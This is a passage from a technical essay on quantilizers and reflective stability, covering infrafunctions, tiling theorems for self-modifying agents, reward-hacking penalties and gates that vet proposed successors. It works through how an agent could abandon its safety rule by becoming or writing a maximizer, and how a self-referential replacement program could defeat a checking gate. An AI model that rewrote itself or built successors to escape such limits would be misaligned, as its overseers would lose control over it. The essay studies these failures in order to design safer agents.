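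At $p = 1$ the exponent is zero, so all actions above the cutoff keep their relative probabilities under $\nu$, and the agent is a quantilizer. At $p = 2$, if one action is three times as far above the cutoff as another, its probability relative to $\nu$ is three times as large. At $p = \infty$ the agent is a maximizer, except that it never takes an action that $\nu$ rules out. If no score is wrong by more than 0.005, the agent gains nothing by spreading the risk across actions.

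The three budgets represent very different beliefs, even though they are numerically equal. An error of 0.5 on action 100 measures 0.005 at $p = 1$, 0.05 at $p = 2$ and 0.5 at infinity. If that error is possible, only the first row's guarantee holds. An agent with $p = 2$ and a budget of 0.05, which is large enough to allow this error, spreads its choice over actions 81 to 100 and can guarantee only 0.809.

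Each of these agents, including the maximizer, approves of its own rule. Worst-case reasoning doesn't by itself favour randomizing. A quantilizer that came to trust a root-mean-square limit instead of an average one would have a reason to stop quantilizing.

Research on training language models has reached something close to the $p = 2$ case, where the penalty is $\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$ and $\chi^2$ (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far $\mu$ is from $\nu$. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that optimizing a flawed reward with a chi-squared penalty improves the true reward if the two rewards correlate well enough when a trusted reference policy is acting. The penalty applies to how often the agent visits each situation and what it does there. In tests on several environments where agents are known to game the reward, it did better in every one than the usual penalty on individual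 action probabilities.

The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty has to be. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) sets the strength to the standard deviation of the flawed reward times $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, where $r$ is the correlation. With a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.9 gives a strength of 0.44, and a correlation of 0.99 gives 0.14. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing among a model's answers. The best achievable result depends on the scoring model's mean-squared error and on how much probability the base model gives to good answers, and a chi-squared penalty can achieve that result where best-of-n may not. None of this work concerns agents that rewrite themselves, but it suggests that an error measured under a trusted distribution is a workable assumption.

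### Staying consistent over time

An agent that acts over time needs to update its infrafunction as it goes, and the obvious way of doing this fails. Suppose the agent draws from the top ten actions and gets action 97. Taken alone, action 97 has a guaranteed score of only 0.47, because the adversary could put the whole error there. Drawing again has a guaranteed score of 0.905, so an agent that reconsidered at this point would keep redrawing and never act.

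It is a mistake to consider only the case where the agent draws 97, because the adversary has one budget to cover every possible draw and the agent usually draws something else. If the agent always acts on its draw, the overall distribution is the original one and scores 0.905. If it redraws whenever it gets 97, each of the other nine actions becomes eleven times as likely as under $\nu$, and the overall score falls to about 0.899, so acting on the draw is the better policy when judged before the draw.

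Diffractor's update rule builds this in. Let $h$ be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has done and observed. Each utility function $V$ in the set becomes a new function of what happens next:

$$V_h(\text{future}) = P(h)\,V(h, \text{future}) + \mathbb{E}\big[V \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{not } h}\big].$$

$P(h)$ is the probability that this history would come about. The last term is the value that the agent's policy earns, according to $V$, in all the histories that didn't happen. The agent's future actions can't change this term, but it differs from one $V$ to another. If it is large for some $V$, that $V$ is unlikely to be the worst case and the agent can mostly ignore it. The agent now needs to attend to the utility functions for which the term is small.

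The dynamic consistency theorem (Theorem 3) states that an agent following this rule does at least as well, by its original infrafunction, as it would by switching to any other infrafunction after $h$. An ordinary utility function is an infrafunction with a single member, so the theorem also covers switching to maximizing $U$. The theorem holds because, with the update, the score of a plan for the future equals the original score of the whole policy that contains it, so the same plan is best under both.

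The rule also explains why the agent in the two-digit example should finish the pair it sampled. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average true utility was 15 for finishing the pair and 13 for quantilizing afresh. These averages are also the guaranteed scores. An agent that updates correctly sees this because it considers the other first digits it might have chosen.

Besides the current goal, a successor therefore needs to know what the original agent would have done in situations that never arose, or at least how much each candidate utility function would have gained from them. A successor that starts from the present and ignores those situations has the redrawing problem.

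### What the theorem leaves out

Theorem 3 holds for a known environment. The agent can calculate the probability of every history under any policy, so it never has to learn how the world works. It also has unlimited computation, so it can find the exact worst utility function in an infinite set and the exact best policy against it, taking every alternative history into account.

Even the single-choice problem may be too hard in practice. A reader of Taylor's early work doubted that any tractable algorithm could solve it in general, and suggested limiting the adversary to hidden costs that a computer can represent and learn. Designers could then train the adversary and the quantilizer against each other. The guarantee would cover only the kinds of error the trained adversary could find.

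The theorem also covers only changes of goal. It compares an agent that perfectly pursues the updated infrafunction with one that perfectly pursues some other infrafunction. It doesn't compare different ways of forming beliefs, or a slow exact search with a fast approximate one. Gillen objects that keeping a goal in this sense is not strongly related to reflective stability, at least as he defines it. An agent could keep its infrafunction whatever it observed and still write a program that doesn't randomize.

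Whether that program is a problem depends on whether the infrafunction accounts for its effects. Diffractor's utility functions for agents over time depend only on the history of the agent's own actions and observations. If a program causes damage that the agent never observes, that history doesn't include the damage.

Finally, "at least as well" allows ties. Under the theorem, an agent has no incentive to switch, but it may still switch to something that scores the same.

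### When the base distribution contains the upgrade

The comparison of 0.905 with 0.50 depends on the assumption that the agent judges a successor by the action the successor takes. A small change to the setup removes that assumption. The option "become a maximizer" now has a probability of 0.1 under $\nu$ and a stated utility of 1, since the maximizer will take action 100. The hundred actions share the other 0.9 equally, so each has a probability of 0.009, and $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.005.

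The agent now looks for the cutoff at which the average excess under $\nu$ is 0.005. It comes to about 0.959, so the agent keeps "become a maximizer" and actions 96 to 100. Their total probability under $\nu$ is $0.1 + 5 \times 0.009 = 0.145$, and the agent becomes a maximizer with probability

$$\frac{0.1}{0.145} \approx 0.69.$$

An agent that responds optimally to its uncertainty gives up its rule 69% of the time. Its reasoning is sound given its assumptions. If the budget of 0.005 is right, an option with a base probability of 0.1 can hide a harm of at most $0.005/0.1 = 0.05$, so the agent concludes that becoming a maximizer can be only slightly worse than it looks.

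But the budget is wrong. If action 100 has a hidden cost of 0.5, so does the option that leads to it, and the average cost under $\nu$ is 0.0545, eleven times the assumed figure. Designers who knew this and set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0545 would get a more careful agent, which would spread its choice over actions 75 to 100 as well as the upgrade. It would still become a maximizer about 30% of the time.

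One of Diffractor's readers ran into the same difficulty. Any quantilizer acts as if it believed some error budget, so he nearly concluded that every quantilizer must be reflectively stable. Then he considered a base distribution that always takes actions that turn the agent into something else. In that case, every distribution with a finite score also makes the agent stop following its rule.

The alternative is to define $\nu$ over final behaviour. Each of the hundred actions gets a probability of 0.01, whoever takes it, and "become a maximizer" counts as a way of making action 100 happen. Choosing it for certain then scores 0.50, as before, so the agent won't do it.

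Even this doesn't quite preserve the rule. The best distribution includes action 100 with probability 0.1, and the agent is indifferent between taking that action itself and creating a maximizer to take it, so it could become a maximizer up to a tenth of the time without lowering its score. This limit falls as the successor acts for longer. If the successor chooses from the hundred actions twice, a maximizer takes action 100 both times. That pair has probability 0.0001 under $\nu$, so a 0.1-quantilizer over pairs could become a maximizer at most one time in a thousand.

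Designers can't get a distribution over final behaviour just by working out where each first choice leads. In the example, that would give action 100 a probability of 0.109 (its own 0.009 plus 0.1 from the upgrade), and the agent would behave exactly as before. They need an independent reason to trust the distribution of outcomes, such as a record of what happened when nobody could delegate the work to a maximizer.

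### Judging what other agents do

Gillen's main criticism is that an ordinary quantilizer is already stable if the budget holds, so the infrafunction adds nothing to its stability. He still thinks infrafunctions are useful because they may make a tight budget easier to obtain and may let an agent recognize a bad successor without computing the consequences of every policy.

Warning an agent about a dangerous region through the base distribution is awkward, because designers have to lower the probability of every policy that leads there. Gillen suggests drawing simple, conservative boundaries around familiar situations and policies. When a plan crosses a boundary, the infrafunction gives the adversary more power, which makes the plan's worst case much lower. For a delivery company, one boundary might be the largest number of trucks ever sent through a town in a day. A plan to send more could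 still have a high stated utility, but the agent would have to consider that it might be a disaster.

Because the boundaries are simple, an agent might learn them from a general description or from fairly few examples, mostly of ordinary situations. Gillen also expects simple, conservative boundaries to work better against an agent that searches hard for a way around them. Nobody has shown that such boundaries exist for a realistic task, and he presents the idea as his best guess.

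His second reason concerns child agents, which are programs the agent writes to do part of its work. Suppose a program always takes action 100, and writing it has probability 0.3 under $\nu$, with the other 0.7 split equally among the hundred actions. If the infrafunction is applied only to the agent's first choice, always writing the program has a penalty of $0.005/0.3$, or about 0.017, and scores 0.983. Without the program, the agent could guarantee only about 0.885. If the program's action is counted as the agent's own, the relevant base probability is 0.007 and the score drops to 0.286.

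An agent with an infrafunction of this second kind can see that a particular optimizer is a bad idea when considering whether to write it. It also has a reason to make its child agents randomize, because the worst-case calculation that makes it randomize also applies to anything that acts on its behalf. Gillen adds that an infrafunction defined only over the agent's policies wouldn't save any work, because whoever set the budget would already have had to calculate the consequences of most policies.

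He thinks designers can't avoid one drawback of an infrafunction that scores histories, or whole courses of events. The agent wants to stay in familiar territory, so it has an incentive to stop people from doing things that lead to unfamiliar situations, even when those things are good. An infrafunction over policies gives it much less reason to interfere. But an infrafunction that leaves out people's effects on the world would probably also leave out the effects of the agent's own programs.

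### Is the worst case the right standard?

If the agent took the less pessimistic approach of averaging the possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, it would again have a reason to become a maximizer, because the average is just another utility function. Suppose it believes that exactly one of the hundred actions is worth 0.5 less than it appears, and that each is equally likely to be that one. Every action then loses 0.005 in expectation, so the ranking stays the same and action 100 is the best choice, with an expected utility of 0.995.

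One of Diffractor's readers proposed a compromise in which the agent considers the worst tenth of the possibilities instead of the single worst. The average over the worst tenth is also an infrafunction, so it can in principle support randomizing, but it doesn't in this example. If the agent always takes action 100, that action is the bad one in only a tenth of those worst cases, so its average loss is 0.05 and its score is 0.95. Spreading the choice over the top ten actions also loses 0.05, but from a lower starting score, so the agent would take action 100. If it considered only the worst hundredth, it would consider a single possibility and act as the 0.1-quantilizer again. The fraction of possibilities to consider plays the same role as $\varepsilon$ and is no easier to choose.

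A different way to soften the standard is to make the adversary pay for unlikely possibilities. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts from a probability distribution over the reward of each answer a language model might give. The adversary may replace this distribution with a worse one, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. The resulting reward is

$$-\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

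If an action is worth 1 with probability 0.99 and 0.5 with probability 0.01, this gives 0.994 when $\beta = 1$, 0.909 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.546 when $\beta = 0.01$. Designers can therefore use $\beta$ to choose any degree of caution between the average and the worst case. But this adversary adjusts the value of each answer separately, so an agent that cared only about the adjusted values would choose the answer with the highest one. In that paper, a separate penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. An agent has a reason to randomize only if the adversary has a budget that it can move from one action to another.

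According to *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022), penalizing an agent for departing from a reference policy $\nu$ is equivalent to having it plan against such an adversary, one that makes worst-case changes to its rewards. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the adversary can choose any hidden costs $c$ for which $\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[e^{c/\beta}] \le 1$, and the agent's best response is to take each action with probability proportional to $\nu(a)\,e^{U(a)/\beta}$. Many systems trained with such a penalty therefore already act as though they expected corrupted rewards.

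*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines the worst case as the largest regret instead of the lowest value. Regret is the gap between what the agent got and the best it could have got under the same utility function. An agent that minimizes its largest regret tries to avoid both missing an action that is secretly excellent and taking one that is secretly bad.

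Suppose the errors in the hundred scores can add up to at most 0.5, in either direction. The maximizer's largest possible regret is then 0.49, and the 0.1-quantilizer's is slightly worse at 0.495. The best rule lowers this to 0.4335. It chooses among the same ten actions as the quantilizer but favours the higher-scoring ones, with probabilities rising in steps of 0.02 from 0.01 for action 91 to 0.19 for action 100. An agent that cared about regret would therefore keep randomizing but drop the quantilizing rule.

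Some readers were uneasy about relying on randomness. One felt that a design is unstable if it needs randomness for its evaluations to come out right, though he had no alternative in mind. Diffractor points out that a concave score can also arise without pessimism. The geometric average of several nonnegative utility functions, as used in the Nash bargaining solution for dividing gains between parties, is also an infrafunction. The cook who averaged the two kinds of guest in this way would still toss the coin, as a fair compromise between them. Diffractor doesn't know which set of utility functions this average corresponds to, but the standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives one. If the two kinds of guest have utility functions $V_1$ and $V_2$, the geometric average is the worst case over all the functions $(\lambda V_1 + V_2/\lambda)/2$ with $\lambda > 0$.

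## Trusting a successor whose choices cannot be computed in advance

Diffractor's agent can compare successors exactly because it has unlimited computation. A real agent would often build a successor to work out things it can't, so it would have to judge the successor without knowing what the successor will do. The agent would face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it hasn't had time to compute. Theorists have proved that some maximizers can trust themselves in roughly this position. No published theorem seems to cover quantilizers, and the best proof for maximizers fails for quantilizers at identifiable steps.

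### Judging a successor in the abstract

An agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. So a self-improving agent has to reason about its successors abstractly. Someone who asks a grandmaster to finish a chess game can't predict the next move but can still expect to win. MIRI adds that the usual framework of expected utility maximization doesn't reflect this principle.

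Part of the abstract judgment is easy for a quantilizer, because the $1/q$ cap on each action holds whatever scores the successor assigns. A successor with random scores would choose among the hundred actions as if drawing directly from $\nu$. Even if the scores were rigged in favour of action 100, a 0.1-quantilizer would take that action only a tenth of the time.

The first agent can therefore know the limit on its successor's average hidden cost without predicting any of the successor's choices. It can't learn in the same way how much stated utility the successor will get, or whether an action the successor draws will build a maximizer.

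### Trust by proof

The first formal work on this problem, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff in 2013, concerned agents that reason by proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, but it knows that the successor will have a safety proof for each of them. To conclude that those actions will be safe, the agent must also prove that any action provably safe in the system is in fact safe.

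Löb's theorem prevents this. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard formal system for whole numbers. Let $\Box\varphi$ be the arithmetical sentence meaning that $\varphi$ has a proof in PA. Then

$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA} \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } \mathrm{PA} \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". So the system can prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can already prove $\varphi$ itself.

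If an agent could prove in general that its system's safety proofs are correct, it could prove that pressing the red button is safe if the system proves it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove that pressing the button is safe, even if the button sets off a bomb. An agent whose system proves only true sentences therefore can't prove that its safety proofs are correct in general. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the resulting inability to trust a successor the "Löbian obstacle".

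The agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor a weaker system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor must then give its own successor a still weaker system. If the first agent's system is ten levels above the basic one, the line of successors can continue for ten generations, and the last agent can't approve another like itself.

MIRI thought it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Another approach is to use probabilistic reasoning instead. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with observing, also in 2013, that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not prove that probabilistic agents tile.

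### A market in unproved sentences

An agent that reasons with probabilities needs a way to assign them to mathematical claims it hasn't settled. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, is one way to do this. One of the four, Taylor, had proposed quantilizers the year before. Levine describes logical induction as a market in which each sentence is a stock. On day $n$, the sentence $\varphi$ has a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability, while a slow process of deduction reveals more and more theorems. The prices must be such that no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks a limited amount can make unlimited profit.

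For example, nobody can check the sentence "the $10^{50}$th decimal digit of $\pi$ is 7", and 0.1 is a sensible price for it. If the market priced a long series of such sentences at 0.3, a trader could sell all of them and profit as deduction settled them one by one, assuming the digits keep behaving as though they were random. An agent can use the same market to price sentences about a successor, such as "the successor will take action 97" or "this plan is worth more than 0.9".

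These prices become reliable only in the long run, which makes tiling difficult. An early result shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that chooses actions using a logical inductor eventually expects to do at least as well by making its own later choices as by letting another program choose for a fixed number of steps. But the agent must be able to compute the other program's actions quickly and in advance, so the result covers only successors that the agent can already predict.

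The number of steps has to stay fixed because the proof builds up trust one step at a time, and each extra step requires another set of price estimates to have become accurate. If the number of steps grows every day, there may never be a day when all the required estimates are accurate. The agent also learns little about actions it doesn't take. A logical inductor is good at judging the results of the agent's usual behaviour but poor at judging anything else, including the agent's first rewrite of its own program.

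### A theorem for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues prove their main tiling theorem for a version of updateless decision theory, or UDT, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. It therefore pays the \$10 in counterfactual mugging even after seeing the coin land heads. In symbols, its response to an observation $o$ is

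$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big],$$

where $u$ is the agent's utility and $p$ is its prior, the set of probabilities it held before observing anything.

This version, UDT 1.0, picks the response to each observation separately, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets doing so, and then presses a button again, knowing this is the second time. It gets \$10 for two greens, \$5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it believes its other press is red with probability $r$, pressing red is worth $5r$ and pressing green $10(1-r)$. It therefore presses red whenever $r$ is above two thirds, although two greens would be better.

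UDT 1.1 avoids this problem by choosing the best complete policy at the start. Proving that it tiles is easy, because every policy that involves self-modification has a counterpart that behaves identically without it. But Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since a single calculation settles everything and leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. A policy-level quantilizer avoids the problem in the same way. Neither approach is realistic for a powerful agent, which has to do some new thinking in new situations.

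The more interesting theorem concerns UDT 1.0, which considers each response while unsure of the others. It concludes that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one, given five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: a self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation. The response it fixes can't be another self-modification.
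- Fine-grained fairness: modifying oneself is worth the same as pretending to, if the agent would make the fixed response anyway. A robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron gets the same result as one that only appears to, as long as both later act the same way.
- Faith in joint argmax: suppose the agent compares combinations of an action now and a response later. If it knows only that its later response will be "whatever the best combination contains", it must expect at least as much utility as the best combination offers.
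- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the later response that looks best by itself also belongs to the best combination.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will respond according to its own rule, though it may not know which response that will be.

To see how the proof works, consider an agent that loads a van or a truck now and will choose a northern or southern route later. The truck is worth 0.9 with the southern route and 0.4 with the northern one, and the van is worth 0.7 and 0.3. The agent could also modify itself in a way that looks from the outside like loading the van and forces it to go north later. The proof moves from this option to simply loading the truck, and the value never falls along the way:

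| What the agent evaluates | Value | What justifies the step |
|---|---|---|
| Modify itself while appearing to load the van | 0.3 | Starting point |
| Load the van, given that it will go north | 0.3 | Fairness |
| Load the truck, given that it will go north | 0.4 | The truck is the best choice with that route |
| Load the truck and go south | 0.9 | This is the best combination |
| Load the truck, given that it will take the route in the best combination | 0.9 | Faith in joint argmax |
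| Load the truck, given that it will take the route that looks best by itself | 0.9 | Action coordination |
| Load the truck | 0.9 | Knowledge of the decision procedure |

The first four rows only compare values of given combinations, which any agent could do. The last three rely on the agent taking the best available route when the time comes.

### How much the agent has to know

The theorem only narrowly satisfies the Vingean principle. The agent in this proof doesn't need to know which route it will take, but faith in joint argmax requires it to value its later choice at least as highly as if it had already found the best one. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also places one expectation inside another, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which is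 difficult to do without contradiction.

Replacing the idealized probabilities with a logical inductor creates another problem. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything because it has done little computation. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act on later calculations whenever that is to its advantage. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should use them and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay.

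They haven't yet found a way to build this into a logical inductor. One difficulty is that the agent's "observations" would have to include the results of its own thinking, and a sentence that lists all its current prices is far longer than any sentence it has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for pricing such long sentences, which solves the problem of length but not the others.

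*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and unreviewed draft from September 2025 or later, tries to weaken the theorem's assumptions. It first allows the faith assumption to be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. Since the proof uses this assumption only once and the later steps are exact, the conclusion is also wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. In the delivery example, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 would mean no self-modification could look more than 0.05 better than the best ordinary action. If the last two steps are also inexact, their errors add to the total rather than multiplying it.

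The draft then reduces these errors by using a learning agent that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023. The agent considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and predicts its reward. If tests confirm a hypothesis's predictions, the agent must eventually expect at least that much reward. It also can't keep overestimating the reward it will get. Together, these requirements push its average shortfall from the best combination towards zero. If the best combination beats the next best by 0.2, as in the delivery example, and the average shortfall has fallen to 0.01, the agent has chosen a worse combination at most 5% of the time.

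Even so, the theorems prove less than the title suggests. The main version still assumes that the agent's action in one situation is no evidence about its action in the other. Suppose one action is worth 0.9 if the agent responds well in the other situation and 0.2 if it responds badly, while a second action is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 either way. But if agents that take the first action tend to respond badly in the other situation, and agents that take the second tend to respond well, then the first action is usually worth 0.2 and the second 0.8. Newcomb's problem has the same structure.

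The draft can drop this assumption if the agent never stops trying every combination, even as it does so less and less often, and the average reward from each combination stays the same. The agent doesn't have to try any irreversible self-modification, because it can pretend to make the modification and rely on fairness for the rest.

Every version still defines self-modification narrowly, as changing one response and leaving the agent's inductor in place. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a successor with its own inductor would have a second system of prices, and it is an open question how the first agent should value that successor. The results therefore don't yet apply to an agent that builds another agent.

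### The same steps for a quantilizer

Suppose now that a 0.1-quantilizer will make the later choice from the hundred actions. Fairness, limited self-modification and the comparisons of given combinations can stay as they are. Knowledge of the decision procedure is easy to restate, since the agent can be certain that it will draw from its top tenth without knowing which action it will draw.

But a self-modification that forces the agent to take action 100 is still worth 0.045 more than leaving the choice open. The theorem's conclusion is therefore false for a quantilizer that judges its options by stated utility. Better reasoning would not change this, because it would only make the agent more certain of the 0.045 difference.

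Coordination also fails for a quantilizer, even in problems where it holds for a maximizer. In the two-digit example, the best second digit is 9 whatever the first digit was, but the second digits that a policy-level quantilizer can accept depend on the first. An agent that trusts its later self to "apply the rule" therefore has to specify which threshold the rule will use.

Fairness helps a maximizer but can be a problem for a quantilizer. It gives a real self-modification and a pretended one the same stated utility. This tie is enough to show that a maximizer has no need to modify itself. But if both options are in a quantilizer's top fraction, it chooses between them in proportion to their probabilities under $\nu$. People change settings in their software much more often than they pretend to. If the real change has a probability of 0.009 and the pretence 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer makes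 the real change 9% of the time and pretends 1% of the time.

An agent with an infrafunction looks like a better candidate for this kind of proof because it does maximize, though over distributions instead of single actions. Continuing to quantilize already has a higher guaranteed score than being forced to take action 100. A version of the proof might work if faith in the best action were replaced with faith in the best distribution. The agent would then have to know its later self's guaranteed score before working out that self's distribution, and the score is a worst case over infinitely many utility functions. Under Diffractor's update rule, it would also need estimates for all the histories that didn't happen. Both requirements seem harder to meet than the assumption Demski and colleagues already consider too strong.

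### Errors near the cutoff

A quantilizer under logical uncertainty ranks actions by estimates of their stated utility, and small errors can move actions across the cutoff. In the example of the hundred actions, suppose the agent overestimates actions 89 and 90 by 0.02 and underestimates actions 91 and 92 by the same amount:

| Action | Stated utility | Estimate | Correct probability | Actual probability |
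|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 91 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0 |

This lowers the average stated utility only slightly, from 0.955 to 0.951. In general, if no estimate is wrong by more than $e$, the average falls by at most $2e$, because the agent can overestimate each action it keeps by up to $e$ and underestimate each action it should have kept by up to $e$.

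The hidden cost can change much more. Suppose that action 90 has a hidden cost of 5 and the other actions have none. The average under $\nu$ is 0.05, so the guarantee caps a 0.1-quantilizer's average at 0.5. With exact scores, it would never take action 90, and its average hidden cost would be 0. With the estimates in the table, it takes action 90 a tenth of the time, and its average reaches the cap of 0.5. The guarantee holds in both cases, but a designer who had counted on action 90 staying below the cutoff would have been wrong.

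The same applies if action 90 builds a maximizer. An argument that the agent keeps its rule because rule-changing actions rank too low relies on accurate estimates near the cutoff. The $m/q$ limit, where $m$ is the total probability of rule-changing actions under $\nu$, doesn't depend on the estimates, since it holds even if these actions rank highest. Here $m$ is 0.01, so the limit is 0.1, and the agent reaches it in the table.

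Errors that vanish on average, as in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, would help, because large errors would become rare. The gap between actions 90 and 91 is 0.01, so the agent keeps the correct ten actions whenever all its errors are below 0.005. If the largest error in each round averages 0.001, it can reach 0.005 in at most 20% of rounds, and if it averages 0.0001, in at most 2%. With a million actions spread over the same range of scores, the gaps would be about ten thousand times smaller, and the errors would have to shrink by the same factor.

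An agent whose average error rate falls toward zero can still make infinitely many mistakes. Suppose the ranking goes wrong only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. After 10,000 rounds, the agent has made 100 mistakes, a rate of 1%, and the rate keeps falling. This is excellent for an agent that collects a reward each round, because it can make up its losses later, but losing the rule may be permanent. If each mistake gives the agent a 0.1 chance of building a maximizer, the probability that it still has its rule after 10,000 rounds is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003.

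Learning also depends on trying actions. If a quantilizer scores a good action too low, it stops taking it and may never discover the mistake. It can explore by sometimes drawing directly from $\nu$, which is safe in one respect, because it makes no action more likely than the cap allows. Rare actions would take a long time to learn about, since an action with a probability of one in a million turns up on average once in a million such draws. And if the agent never stops exploring and rule-changing actions always have the same small probability, it will eventually take one. To prevent this, designers would have to recognize these actions and replace them with simulated versions.

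### The form a theorem would take

A tiling theorem for quantilizers would have to limit the probability of a rule change, because the absence of a strict preference tells us little about what a quantilizer will do. One such limit is easy to prove. Let $m_t$ be the highest total probability that $\nu$ gives to rule-changing actions in any situation the agent could be in at step $t$ with its rule intact. Then for a step-level quantilizer,

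$$P(\text{the rule changes within } T \text{ steps}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t.$$

This follows from applying the cap at each step and adding up the risks. It holds for any ranking, so logical uncertainty about utilities does not affect it. If $q = 0.01$ and $m_t$ starts at 0.00001 and falls as the inverse square of the step number, the sum over all future steps is about 0.0000164. The agent then keeps its rule forever with probability at least 0.998.

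The inequality assumes that $m_t$ is small and keeps falling, which is the difficult part. To be useful to designers, a theorem would have to derive this from facts about $\nu$ and the agent's surroundings that they could check beforehand. It would need to rule out ordinary actions, such as installing an optimization library, that make later rule changes more likely.

The theorem would also have to specify what a successor must preserve. Requiring the same $q$ is too weak, as the two-digit example showed, while requiring the same program would forbid harmless improvements. A better candidate is the cap over the whole run, under which no course of action, including everything that successors do, becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the original $\nu$. The theorem would also need a rule for extending $\nu$ to new kinds of action.

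Finally, the theorem would have to allow for the agent's uncertainty about which actions change the rule. Whether a 10,000-line program amounts to a maximizer depends on what it does when it runs, and the agent may be no better at predicting that than at predicting a successor's choices.

### Checking a modification before accepting it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the safeguard of having a program check every proposed modification. This program, called a gate, reads the current agent and a proposed replacement and must always stop with a decision to accept or reject. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. The paper proves that no gate is both if replacements can be any program and improvement depends on what the program eventually does.

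The proof constructs a replacement that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, ensures that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

The same construction works against a gate meant to accept exactly the successors that quantilize. The successor runs the gate on itself, then maximizes if the gate accepts it and quantilizes if the gate rejects it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result for gates is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any nontrivial question about the behaviour of all programs. They extend their result to a search program that needs to find only one improvement among the proposals.

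Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help either. If a randomized gate gave the right answer at least two thirds of the time on every input, a deterministic program could go through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the gate's probability of accepting, and accept whenever that was at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which can't exist. Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to write a replacement that defeats it, but such a replacement still exists.

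These are worst-case results about unrestricted programs. Each half of the requirement is easy to meet alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound. A gate that demands a proof of improvement is also sound if its proof system is sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it misses infinitely many real improvements.

Quantilizers are well suited to this kind of one-sided check because their cap doesn't depend on the scores. The gate could let a successor change only the code that assigns scores, and require it to reuse the original code that draws from $\nu$, keeps a fraction $q$ of the draws and picks one at random. The scoring code would run under a time limit and could only return a number. Any successor that passed would respect the cap in each choice, however strange its scores. The gate would reject many harmless successors, such as a quantilizer with a faster way of sampling, and it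 wouldn't detect when an action the successor draws would build a maximizer.

Guarantees are also possible if the gate judges a limited number of proposals by how they perform within a fixed time, since it can run them all. But performance within that time may be the wrong measure. Moser and colleagues give an example in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the true one. The first program solves all ten tasks but exceeds the time limit on each, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. With each update, the program solves one more task within the limit and can no longer solve another at all. After five updates, all approved by the gate, both scores are 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

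A line of quantilizers could drift in a similar way. Suppose each successor is a 0.1-quantilizer but takes its base distribution from its predecessor's recorded actions. The first agent uses $\nu$ as its base distribution and chooses among actions 91 to 100. The second uses those ten actions as its base distribution, so its top tenth contains only action 100. A gate that compared each agent only with its immediate predecessor would measure a tenfold cap both times, although action 100 is now a hundred times as likely as under $\nu$. To detect this drift, the gate would have to compare every successor with $\nu$.

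## Fixed points and quantilizers that choose their own rules

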